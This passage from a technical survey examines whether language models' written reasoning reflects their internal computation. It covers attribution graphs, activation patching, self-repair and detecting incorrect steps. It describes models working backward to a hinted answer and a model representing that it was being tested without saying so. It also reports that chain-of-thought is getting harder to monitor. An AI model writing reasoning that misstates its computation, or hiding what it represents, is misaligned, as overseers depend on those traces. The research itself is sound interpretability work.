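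Lindsey and colleagues checked this interpretation in two ways. First, they suppressed each group of features on the route. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8, and suppressing the features that turned 4 / 5 into 0.8 made a response beginning with 8 less likely. Second, they changed the suggested answer in the text. In the cosine problem, the model wrote new working that led to the new suggested answer. In the square-root problem, it still found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, although it sometimes expressed doubt along the way.

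The second check doesn't require an attribution graph, because anyone with access to the model could change the hint and see that the working follows it. The graph adds the mechanism by showing that the network divided by 5 because it was going to multiply by 5 later. But the graph covers only the token where the model chose the 8. The next step, 5 × 0.8 = 4, may have been a real multiplication of the written number. One trace can therefore contain both a step that the network computed backward and one that it computed as written.

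The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model used the hint. The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find before they looked. They acknowledge that the prompts are somewhat artificial and that an audit without such expectations would be harder.

### Classifying steps by their graphs

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, so that a program could detect them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an automatic detector of this kind, but for incorrect steps. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

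1. They train a separate transcoder for each feed-forward network in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and put the transcoders in place of the originals. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
2. For each step in a trace, they compute an attribution graph from the step's last token.
3. They prune the graph to the parts that account for 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise it as a list of numbers. Some are overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the uncertainty about the next token. Others describe how strong and influential the features are. A third group describes the graph's topology, meaning the pattern of its connections, such as its density and the length of its paths.
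4. A classifier that combines many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The traces came from Llama's solutions to computer-generated arithmetic problems, computer-generated true-or-false expressions, and GSM8K problems. For the generated problems, the researchers kept a correctness label only if a program and a larger Llama model agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model's labels. They discarded everything after the first error in a trace, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that starts from a wrong number counts as correct.

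They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Problems | Share of steps that are incorrect | CRV | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

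The best of the other methods used only the model's scores for possible next tokens. Probes trained on the step's average hidden state did little better than chance.

Errors are so rare that, even on arithmetic, CRV would flag many more correct steps than incorrect ones. To catch 95% of the incorrect arithmetic steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 errors and wrongly flag about 366 correct steps. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the errors requires flagging 80% of the correct steps.

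It is also unclear which computation the classifier detects. At the last token of "6 × 20 = 120", the network has already written 120 and is predicting the next token. The graph there may therefore reflect how the network responds to a wrong number rather than how it produced the number. Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token of the previous step. The arithmetic score fell to 85.95 and the true-or-false score to 68.66, while the GSM8K score hardly changed. They suggest that the signs of an error are most complete once the step is finished. The same pattern would appear if the network were detecting its mistake after writing it. A graph traced at the equals sign, where the network predicts the result, would be closer to the computation in question.

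### Weak transfer and little use of topology

A classifier trained on one kind of problem did poorly on the others:

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on true-or-false | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 61.58 | 57.04 |
| True-or-false | 69.59 | 75.87 | 44.37 |
| GSM8K | 55.11 | 45.77 | 70.17 |
| All three | 90.51 | 65.18 | 70.62 |

Two of these scores are below 50, so the signs of error on one task were slightly misleading on another. Training on all three sets restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of sign, though there may be no sign common to all faulty reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns.

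They also removed each group of numbers in turn and retrained the arithmetic classifier. The score fell from 92.47 to 90.89 without the topological numbers, to 89.62 without the overall statistics, and to 88.31 without the strengths and influences of features. The groups overlap, so removing one may understate its importance, and the influence scores come from the graph's arrows. Still, the pattern of connections adds little once the classifier has data on which layers are active and how strongly. This weakly supports the idea that an error has a characteristic graph structure.

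### Two errors corrected through one feature

In an exploratory test, Zhao and colleagues used CRV to find features they could change to correct an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the second step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. Setting this feature to zero made the model write 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

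The second expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). Llama reached 41, then treated the minus sign as "−1 −" and wrote −42. This time Zhao and colleagues strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41.

The paper presents the two corrections as evidence that the structural signs of error play a causal role. But each correction changed the strength of one feature, not the structure of a graph. In the first example, the feature was in the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. The original step begins with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so lowering the probability of "Multiply" might have been enough, with no change to how the network represented the expression. Two successful examples also don't show how often such a change works, or how often it spoils a correct step.

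### Correctness is not faithfulness

The first example also shows why CRV doesn't test whether a trace matches the computation. Llama's multiplication feature was active when it wrote 7 × 14 = 98, so the step, though wrong, may have been an accurate record of what the network did. A perfect detector of incorrect steps would still flag it. The same detector would pass Claude's account of carrying the 1, which described a valid method that its network hadn't used.

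Training a classifier to detect mismatches would require labelled examples of steps that describe the computation that produced them and steps that don't. A program can check that 14 + 7 = 21, but it can't determine from the text where the network got the 14, so the labels would have to come from interventions, such as interchange interventions on written results. The steps in both groups would also need to be correct, or the classifier might again learn to detect errors.

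### From one token to a long trace

Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker, because it needs orders of magnitude more computing than methods that read outputs or hidden states. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end processors, and every step requires a new graph. They chose a model that wasn't specially trained for reasoning, because long searches and changes of approach would have obscured the individual steps.

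An attribution graph explains one token, which makes it hard to apply to a whole trace. In the raspberry problem, a graph traced back from 187 may lead to the written "120". The "120" token has no incoming arrows, because the network receives it as input. To find out why the model wrote 120, a researcher has to trace a second graph from the earlier position and join the two. CRV doesn't do this, since it classifies each step's graph separately.

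Joining graphs would also compound their gaps. As a rough estimate, if each pruned graph kept 80% of the relevant influence and the losses multiplied, a chain of five would keep about a third. A long reasoning trace can have more than a hundred steps. Researchers would also have to decide which features in one graph correspond to which in the next.

A comparison with a written graph may not need all this detail. Researchers could trace only the tokens that state a result and add up the influence of each earlier step on them. This would give a map like the masking scores, but without hiding any text. Researchers would still have to separate the influence of the written number from that of anything else stored at the same position.

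The researchers best placed to give a complete account of a network's mechanisms have become less interested in doing so. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact, but a complete account has proven difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

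Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An account of the internal computation would be most useful for such models, but their written steps would give researchers less to compare it with.

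One newer method translates activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. Such a description could reveal that 120 is present somewhere in the network but, like a probe, wouldn't show whether the next step used that number.

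Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters, so researchers can study the network itself without training a second model to imitate it. If this is right, graphs built from neurons would need no error nodes, and researchers would not have to check whether a replacement model computes the answer in the same way as the original. They would still have to explain why the model attends to one written step and not another, and join the graphs of thousands of tokens.

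## How an intervention can change the computation it tests

Researchers who use text edits, patches or masks assume that, apart from what they change, the network works as it does in an ordinary run. Those who use graph-based methods make the same assumption when they check a graph by intervening on the network. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this assumption seems to fail. Their model relied less on a written number after they altered it, so a simple edit underestimated the number's role.

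### Four experiments on three-digit sums

Kang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, add two three-digit numbers. They chose sums of this size because the model may be able to do them without written steps, which leaves open whether it uses the steps it writes. A program generated 256 traces in a fixed format that imitates the model's own. For 111 + 435, the trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, and adds one part at a time:

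- 111 + 400 = 511
- 511 + 30 = 541
- 541 + 5 = 546

It then states the sum, repeats it in a reminder of what to output, and gives the answer.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number in the text and looked at the next result the model wrote. If the second equation begins with 611 instead of 511, a model that adds the written numbers should write 641. The model wrote the predicted result 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. At one of these steps, it gave the original sum about half the time, even though it only had to copy the final sum from the line before.

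In the second experiment, the model continued freely from 12 altered positions in each trace, which made 3,072 continuations. Two people sorted 60 of them into four categories, and a language model sorted them all:

| What the model did after the altered number | Sorted by people | Sorted by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: carries the error into a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
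| Recovery: adds an unneeded step that cancels the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: carries the error to the end, then states the correct sum | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The recoveries are the clearest sign of a second route to the answer. In one, the researchers changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, and the model continued with "- 325", which gives the correct total of 427. The model could not have got 325 from the altered step alone. Corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the equation, or it may already have had the right answer and written a correction to reach it.

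### Why the altered number lost its effect

The last two experiments concern a single step, "511 + 30 = 541". When Kang and colleagues changed the 511 in this equation, the model wrote the predicted result only 21.1% of the time.

In the third experiment, they left the text alone and patched the activation at that number, one layer at a time, with the activation from a different sum. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted result, while patches above or below that range mostly produced the original one. Patches in the upper layers are expected to fail because they come too late, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also found. A patch in the lowest layers acts much like a text edit, leaving most of the network's layers to process a number that doesn't fit the equation before it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the conflict and that the model then draws on other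 sources.

They also patched every layer up to a chosen one and got a very similar pattern. If later tokens had detected the conflict by reading the altered number in the lowest layers, all these patches should have failed. The researchers infer that the network marks the conflict at the altered number's position, and that a patch in a higher layer overwrites the mark.

Extra information in the patched activation could also explain this result. The activation comes from a sum in which the number was correct, and by layer 5, attention may have added other information from that sum, such as the numbers in its question. The patch would then change several sources at once, making the predicted result more common even if the model treated the written number the same way.

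The fourth experiment avoids this problem by changing only the text and controlling attention directly. Kang and colleagues recorded the attention weights in 20 other sums with unaltered traces. They then ran the 256 sums with an altered number while forcing the network to use the recorded weights, so it could not shift attention away from the altered number. As a control, they did the same with weights from altered versions of the 20 traces.

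| Attention weights | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the altered number | 21.1% |
| Fixed to those from unaltered traces of other sums | 73.3% |
| Fixed to those from altered traces of other sums | 14.7% |

The control makes the 73.3% informative. Forcing a network to use weights from a different problem might disrupt it so much that it follows whatever number the trace contains. If that explained the increase, the weights from altered traces should also have raised the rate, since they came from different problems too, but the rate fell slightly. The increase must therefore depend on how attention differs between ordinary and altered traces. This supports the claim that the model shifts attention when a number has been altered and stops relying on that number. The researchers didn't use each sum's own ordinary weights because they would then have had no control with the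 same mismatch, since fixing an altered run to its own weights changes nothing.

The 73.3% result doesn't show how often the model uses the written 511 in ordinary runs, because the frozen network combines attention from a consistent trace with text that contradicts itself, which doesn't happen in normal use. The feed-forward networks can also still respond to the conflict. At other steps, ordinary weights generally raised the rate too, though usually by less. At the first addition, however, weights from altered traces often made the model write what looked like random numbers, and when the model had to copy the final sum, both sets of fixed weights lowered the rate. Kang and colleagues suspect that mismatched weights damage the computation generally, and that the original answer remains because more routes lead to it.

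Kang and colleagues also looked for a signal that marks altered numbers. They tested a direction in activations that earlier research had found makes models backtrack more often, and which they treat as "doubt". Subtracting it at layer 12 raised the rate at which the model used the altered number from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference between altered and ordinary activations was almost unrelated to this direction. Reducing doubt makes the model more likely to use an altered number, but the experiment doesn't show that the network marks altered numbers with doubt.

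### Two copies and several routes

The number 511 occurs twice in the trace, once as the result of the first equation and once at the start of the second. Changing only the first copy produced the predicted result 9.4% of the time, changing only the second did so 21.1% of the time, and changing both did so every time. The final sum is also stated twice. Altering only the last statement never changed the answer, but altering both changed it 99.2% of the time.

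An experimenter who edited only one copy of the intermediate result would conclude that the model mostly ignores it, while one who edited both would conclude that the model always follows it. Editing both copies leaves a false equation, 111 + 400 = 611, yet the model still used the 611, so disagreement between the copies seems to matter more than wrong arithmetic in triggering the shift in attention.

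When the copies disagree, the model appears to combine several sources. Changing the addends in the first equation to match the altered second copy raised the rate from 21.1% to 52.7%, even though the first 511 was unchanged. Kang and colleagues estimate that with one copy altered, the model mostly uses a third source, probably the two numbers in the question. Single runs often gave substantial probability to both the original result and the predicted one, so the routes seem to operate at the same time.

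Other work also suggests that models use parallel routes. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found attention heads in a Llama-2 model that perform the subtasks a trace describes. They also found that answers often depended on both the question and the trace, and Kang and colleagues cite two later studies with the same result. Lindsey and colleagues found separate routes when a model computed 36 + 59, which suggests that even a single step can use several.

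It is unclear how common these side effects are. The tests used easy sums and traces written by a program. With other prompts, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the model followed the altered number either almost always or almost never at most steps. The Llama model followed it much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. The pattern across layers did recur in GPT-OSS-20B with a second prompt, at a step where the model copies its answer.

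### When a cause looks idle

Mueller (2024) explains the general problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from philosophy. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

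Something similar can happen with two neurons that both feed a third. If either is enough to bring the third close to its maximum, removing one barely changes anything. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. More often the effects add up, and each cause's contribution can be measured. The two copies of 511 look like an example in text, but editing one copy at a time doesn't show whether the model uses both in an ordinary run or uses one only as a backup. An edit also replaces the old number with a conflicting one, which isn't the same as removing a rock.

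Preemption has better support, because later layers can compensate for a disrupted layer during the same run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word changed. Typically, one later attention layer contributed more, and some feed-forward networks that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the loss. If the replaced layer had contributed 2 points to the score, for example, an experimenter would see a fall of only about 0.6 and badly underestimate the layer's contribution.

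The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain its self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced single attention heads in several model families and found self-repair on ordinary text as well as factual prompts. The repair was typically incomplete, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes more than made up for the loss, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every measured effect by the same factor.

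Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. A network divides its final activation by a measure of the activation's size before converting it into scores. Removing a head's output usually makes the activation smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the self-repair they measured to this rescaling.

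Layers may also compensate for each other during normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. This happens on nearly every token, and numbers are among the tokens with the most reversals. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. So if an experimenter weakens a layer, the next layer should reverse less, which hides some of the damage.

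Kang and colleagues distinguish these cases from their own. A backup head does the same job as the head it replaces, so the trace describes the computation equally well before and after the replacement. In their sums, the model switches from a written number to some other source, which changes whether the trace is faithful. A small error in the text is enough to cause this switch, without disabling any part of the network.

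Repair can also happen in the text. If an experimenter deletes a step, the model may write it again. *Thought Branches* (2025) handles this by resampling until similar content no longer appears later in the trace. Important statements of a plan tended to come back after deletion, but had large effects when the researchers kept them out. A single deletion would have made these statements look unimportant because the model would often have restored them.

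Each event in a causal chain may cause the next even when removing the first event would not change the outcome. In another of Mueller's examples, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks, and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway. Similarly, when a model corrects an altered number in its trace, the alteration causes the correction, and the correction leads to the same answer the model would have reached without the alteration.

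### When an idle part looks causal

Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, stores it as three hidden values (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always 0, so it is a dormant pathway.

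Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 3, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The original hidden values are (3, 0, 3). Of h₁ and h₂, only h₁ differs between the two inputs, by 2, and the patch splits that difference equally between them. The result is (4, 1, 3), and the output is 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch produces the output for an input of 5 without changing h₃, which carries the number in ordinary runs. It uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which then changes the output, although neither value contributes to the output in ordinary runs.

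Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then describe one giving something to the other. Researchers had already worked out how the model does this and had found no important role for the feed-forward network in layer 8. But an automatic search found a single direction there that seemed to encode the order of the names. The table shows how much patches reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

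| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward network, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward network, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Removing that part should have made no difference, so the loss shows that the effect was an illusion. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. The researchers could even find an effective direction in the feed-forward network after replacing its weights with random numbers.

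Methods that change a few directions or features are therefore more prone to this problem than methods that replace whole activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, for instance, inserted whole activations that had occurred naturally in another run. But even these can conflict with the rest of the run they are inserted into, as happened with 511.

A network can also respond to an unnatural activation through a unit that ordinary inputs never activate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* builds a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of B makes the network choose A, as an experimenter would predict. But in one of the two cases, the decision comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. Moving the patched activation back into the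 normal range for A removes the effect.

The damage may appear only in some contexts, and nobody can test them all. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces the predicted class in one context and an unexpected third class in another. Whether an unnatural activation is a problem depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. For example, a change that has no effect on later computation can't affect a conclusion about the output. The paper's examples of possibly unnatural interventions include feature experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, some of which multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

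### When almost any graph fits

Causal abstraction requires an alignment between the network and the graph, but its definition places little limit on how complicated that alignment can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit, any network can be aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions.

A sufficiently flexible map between a network's activations and a proposed graph can perform the reasoning that the experimenter attributes to the network. This depends mainly on two conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that an activation always identifies its input, and the activations at each layer must be able to produce every possible output. The map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the graph's intermediate value, and, when the experimenter changes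 that value, select an activation that leads to the required output.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. With flexible non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with two names in language models with random weights. They also found close fits for small trained models that can't do the task.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotation that Geiger's group used. This avoids the problem but assumes that the network stores its information linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some of it in other ways. A linear map could therefore miss a real match, while a more flexible map could produce a false one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between simplicity and accuracy. But they found that the maps needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity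 carries some information. Running the same search on an untrained network would give a baseline for that complexity.

Researchers can often avoid the search when a step is written down. The text shows where "120" is, so they can choose those tokens in advance and replace the whole activation there, as Kudo and colleagues did with equations. This method doesn't fit a map to the desired answers, so the proof gives no reason to expect the test to succeed automatically. The proof is a greater concern when researchers look for an unwritten intermediate result and train a program to find where the network stores it.

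### What the remedies cost

Matched controls, such as the weights that Kang and colleagues took from altered traces, are the most widely applicable remedy. They require extra runs and only rule out explanations that apply to both the intervention and the control. Makelov and colleagues used a more specific check, but it requires knowing which directions can't affect the output. In a feed-forward network, researchers can identify these directions from the weights. In the residual stream after layer 8, every direction could affect at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues considered only the three attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task.

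Freezing attention stops the model from switching to another source of information, but it also blocks responses that are part of its ordinary reasoning, such as looking back to check a result. The feed-forward networks and the rescaling can still compensate. If the frozen attention weights come from other problems, the traces must share a format, which makes the method hard to use on long traces that each proceed differently.

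Another approach keeps patched activations close to natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations* averages natural activations that share the combination of values a patch is meant to produce, then trains the alignment to produce patches near that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a mild version brought patches closer to the natural range without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial networks, the method also helped alignments carry over to classes they hadn't been trained on. But the researcher needs a hypothesis about the variables and enough natural examples of each combination. For the raspberry problem, that means other problems with an intermediate result of 206 and 67 loose raspberries. Patches closer to natural activations may also still activate a hidden pathway.

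Joint interventions address overdetermination directly, and the jump from 21.1% to 100% shows how much they can reveal. Zhao and colleagues use a limited form, altering a step together with the numbers in all earlier steps. Testing every combination is impractical because a 144-sentence trace has 487,344 triples alone. Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time, but this can miss two causes that matter only together.

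Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and inserting it where it isn't. Inserting can reveal a cause that removing misses, because when two causes are each sufficient, removing one leaves the other to produce the effect. But inserting can also activate a dormant pathway, so it too needs the checks for unnatural activations. If changing both copies of 511 together changes the next result, the written number can determine that result, but the test doesn't show which copy the model reads when neither has been changed.

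## Perturbation and graph methods compared

The methods described so far fall into two families. Perturbation-based methods change text or activations and judge the match between computation and text by how the answer changes. Graph-based methods use a graph to choose where to intervene, or produce one to compare with the text. Researchers rarely know how a real model reached its answer, so we begin with imagined models whose computation we can specify.

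### Three models with the same trace

Suppose a model has written "6 × 20 = 120" and "120 + 67 =", and is about to write the total. Three models would all write 187 here:

- The trace model adds 67 to the written 120.
- The question model calculates 6 × 20 + 67 from the question and ignores the trace.
- The fallback model checks the written 120 against the question. If they agree, it adds 67 to the written number. If they conflict, or if it can't read the written number, it calculates the total from the question.

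We assume that each model also gets the 120 at the start of the second equation in its own way, by copying it, recalculating it, or copying it after a check.

Changing both copies of 120 in the text to 206 makes the trace model write 273. The question model still writes 187. The fallback model also writes 187, because 206 conflicts with 6 × 20. An experimenter who sees 187 can't tell whether the model never used the written number or stopped using it because of the edit.

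An interchange patch inserts the activations of "206" from another problem at both copies. The trace model again writes 273 and the question model 187. The fallback model's answer depends on the layer. If the patch goes in below the layers that make the comparison, the network finds a conflict and the model writes 187. If it goes in above them, the comparison has already accepted 120, and the model adds 67 to 206. (A patch in a still higher layer comes too late to affect any of the three.)

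A path cut hides the written 120s from the token that produces the total. Only the trace model's prediction becomes less certain, because the other two models can calculate the total from the question. Saha and colleagues' cuts also hid the written 187, so a question model that was copying its own total into the answer would look like the trace model.

Sentence masking hides "6 × 20 = 120" from all later tokens and keeps the text fixed. The trace model can then no longer predict the 120 that begins the second equation, so its graph has an arrow between the two steps. The other two models can still predict that 120 from the question, so their graphs have no arrow, or only a weak one that reflects wording. If QwQ-32B resembles the fallback model, this alone would explain some of the arrows that masking missed in its traces.

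A probe trained to read 120 at the last equals sign succeeds in all three models, because each has that number there before it adds 67. An attribution graph traced back from 187 leads to the written 120 in the trace and fallback models, and to the question's 6 and 20 in the question model. The fallback model's comparison may not appear in the graph if it only directs attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

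| Test | Trace model | Question model | Fallback model | Models it confuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edit, 120 to 206 | 273 | 187 | 187 | Question and fallback |
| Patch below the comparison | 273 | 187 | 187 | Question and fallback |
| Patch above the comparison | 273 | 187 | 273 | Trace and fallback |
| Path cut | Less certain | No change | No change | Question and fallback |
| Sentence-masking graph | Arrow between the steps | No arrow | No arrow | Question and fallback |
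| Probe for 120 | Finds 120 | Finds 120 | Finds 120 | All three |
| Attribution graph | Leads to the written 120 | Leads to 6 and 20 | Leads to the written 120 | Trace and fallback |

Which confusion matters depends on what we want to know. If we want to know whether the written 120 contributed to 187 in the ordinary run, the fallback model belongs with the trace model, and a text edit misclassifies it. But a text edit classifies all three models correctly if we want to know whether a mistake in the trace would reach the answer, since the fallback model then belongs with the question model.

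Whether a method alters the run matters more here than whether it is a perturbation or graph method. Path cuts and masks are graph-based, but they remove the written number, and the fallback model responds as it does when the number is edited. An attribution graph describes an unaltered run, but researchers confirm such graphs by intervening on the features, which could also trigger the fallback.

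No single test in the table separates all three models, but combining a text edit with a patch above the comparison does. The trace model gives 273 both times, the question model gives 187 both times, and the fallback model gives 187 after the edit and 273 after the patch. None of the three gives 273 after the edit and 187 after the patch, although this pattern is the most common disagreement in one of the two studies that used both methods.

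### Why text edits and patches disagree

In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems, text edits produced the predicted answer more often than patches did (88.2% vs. 76.9%). In Kang and colleagues' sums, a text edit at the step they studied most closely produced the predicted answer only 21.1% of the time, far less often than patches in the middle layers did. The results for the sums fit the fallback model, but those for the lookup problems fit none of the three models.

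One possible explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B can add three-digit numbers without written steps, so it can work out the answer itself when a step looks wrong. But being able to answer without the trace isn't enough to make a model abandon it. Qwen3-4B could also have answered without the trace, using the list of facts in its prompt. That takes the fewest steps for chains of 2 facts, so if the model had done it, text edits should have failed most often on those chains. Instead, they succeeded most often there, at roughly 95–99%, compared with 82–86% on the longest chains. These rates come from adding the text edits' lead over patches to the patch success rates.

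Whether the edit leaves a conflicting copy in place seems to matter more. The 21.1% comes from changing only one of the two copies of the number in the sums. When both were changed, the model followed the edit every time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane deleted everything after the edited step, so their traces never contained a second, conflicting copy of the name. The comparable figures are therefore 100% for the sums and 88.2% for the lookups, which agree fairly well. With both copies changed, no patch could have beaten the text edit in the sums either. Nobody has yet run the opposite test, which would repeat each name in the lookup traces and change only one copy.

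The choice of layer explains part of the remaining difference. In the sums, patches mostly failed below layer 5, as the text edits did. In the lookups, they already worked at layer 4, and no better at layer 8. If early layers check the altered item, we would expect the success rate to start low and then rise. A rate that starts high and only falls suggests that no check interferes. Testing a single layer can't distinguish these patterns.

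The studies also differ in how much the model wrote before being scored. Kang and colleagues scored only the next number, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane let the model continue to its final answer. A model that keeps writing after a patch can repeatedly return to the old name in the text. But the gap was smallest on long chains, where this would make patches fall further behind.

The numbers fit better if patches do worse than edits only at the last step of a chain, where the model just copies the name and the visible name is the old one. A shortfall of 40 points there would produce gaps of 20 points for chains of 2 steps and 6.7 points for chains of 6, because the last step is a smaller share of a longer chain. The observed gaps were 20.2 and 6.6 points. This explanation is a guess, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane break their results down by chain length and not by the position of the step.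 It also fits Qwen3-1.7B less well, because that model's gap stayed between 9 and 19 points at all lengths. Some patches were also incomplete because the procedure cut them short when the two names had different numbers of tokens.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds on how much a model depends on its steps. The sums are a counterexample, because editing one copy gave a far lower score than patching did. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

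### Four interventions that agree

Agreement between methods can be uninformative too. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, altered one step at a time in the traces of five reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters, using competition mathematics problems. They did this in four ways:

- They deleted the step.
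- They replaced it with "Let me think..." and enough dots to match its length.
- They had another model reword it.
- They left the text alone and replaced the step's activations with an average. To get the average, they placed the same step in ten unrelated traces and recorded its activations in each.

The four interventions had highly correlated effects, though the paper gives no correlation coefficients. In the vast majority of cases, none of them meaningfully changed how often the model still answered correctly, so much of the agreement may come from cases where all four had little or no effect.

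Nikankin and colleagues attribute the lack of effect in these experiments to redundancy in the trace: other steps contain enough information to recover the answer. The model was probably not answering from the question alone, because they kept only problems that it got wrong at least four times out of five when it had to answer without reasoning. A long trace can therefore behave like the fallback model even when the problem is too hard to solve without reasoning.

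They also measured how far each intervention moved the activations of later steps, which is a finer measure than its effect on the answer. The effects of the four interventions were again correlated, though deletion and filler generally had larger effects than rewording and averaging. This correlation casts doubt on the interventions as a measure of how much the model uses a step's content. Rewording preserves the content, so it should have little effect even at steps where deletion has a large one. If the two effects rise and fall together, the measure may partly reflect how sensitive the network is to any disturbance at that step.

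Removing steps in groups was more revealing. Nikankin and colleagues built an influence graph from gradients, which estimate how much a small change to one step's input vectors would alter the probability of a later step. They used the graph to choose which steps to try removing, and continued as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and assigned the remaining text a high enough probability. They had already removed steps that gave the answer away, and considered only the part of the trace the model needed to answer. Between 18.0% and 30.8% of those steps remained, depending on the model and the problem set, compared with 21.8–33.4% when the order of removal was random and 31.4–42.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps from the text.

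The graph beat the random order in nine of ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 4 points. So it carries some information about which steps the model doesn't need, though not much more than trial and error finds. It also saves time, because the random procedure has to try every step.

### Tests on models edited to have a known reason

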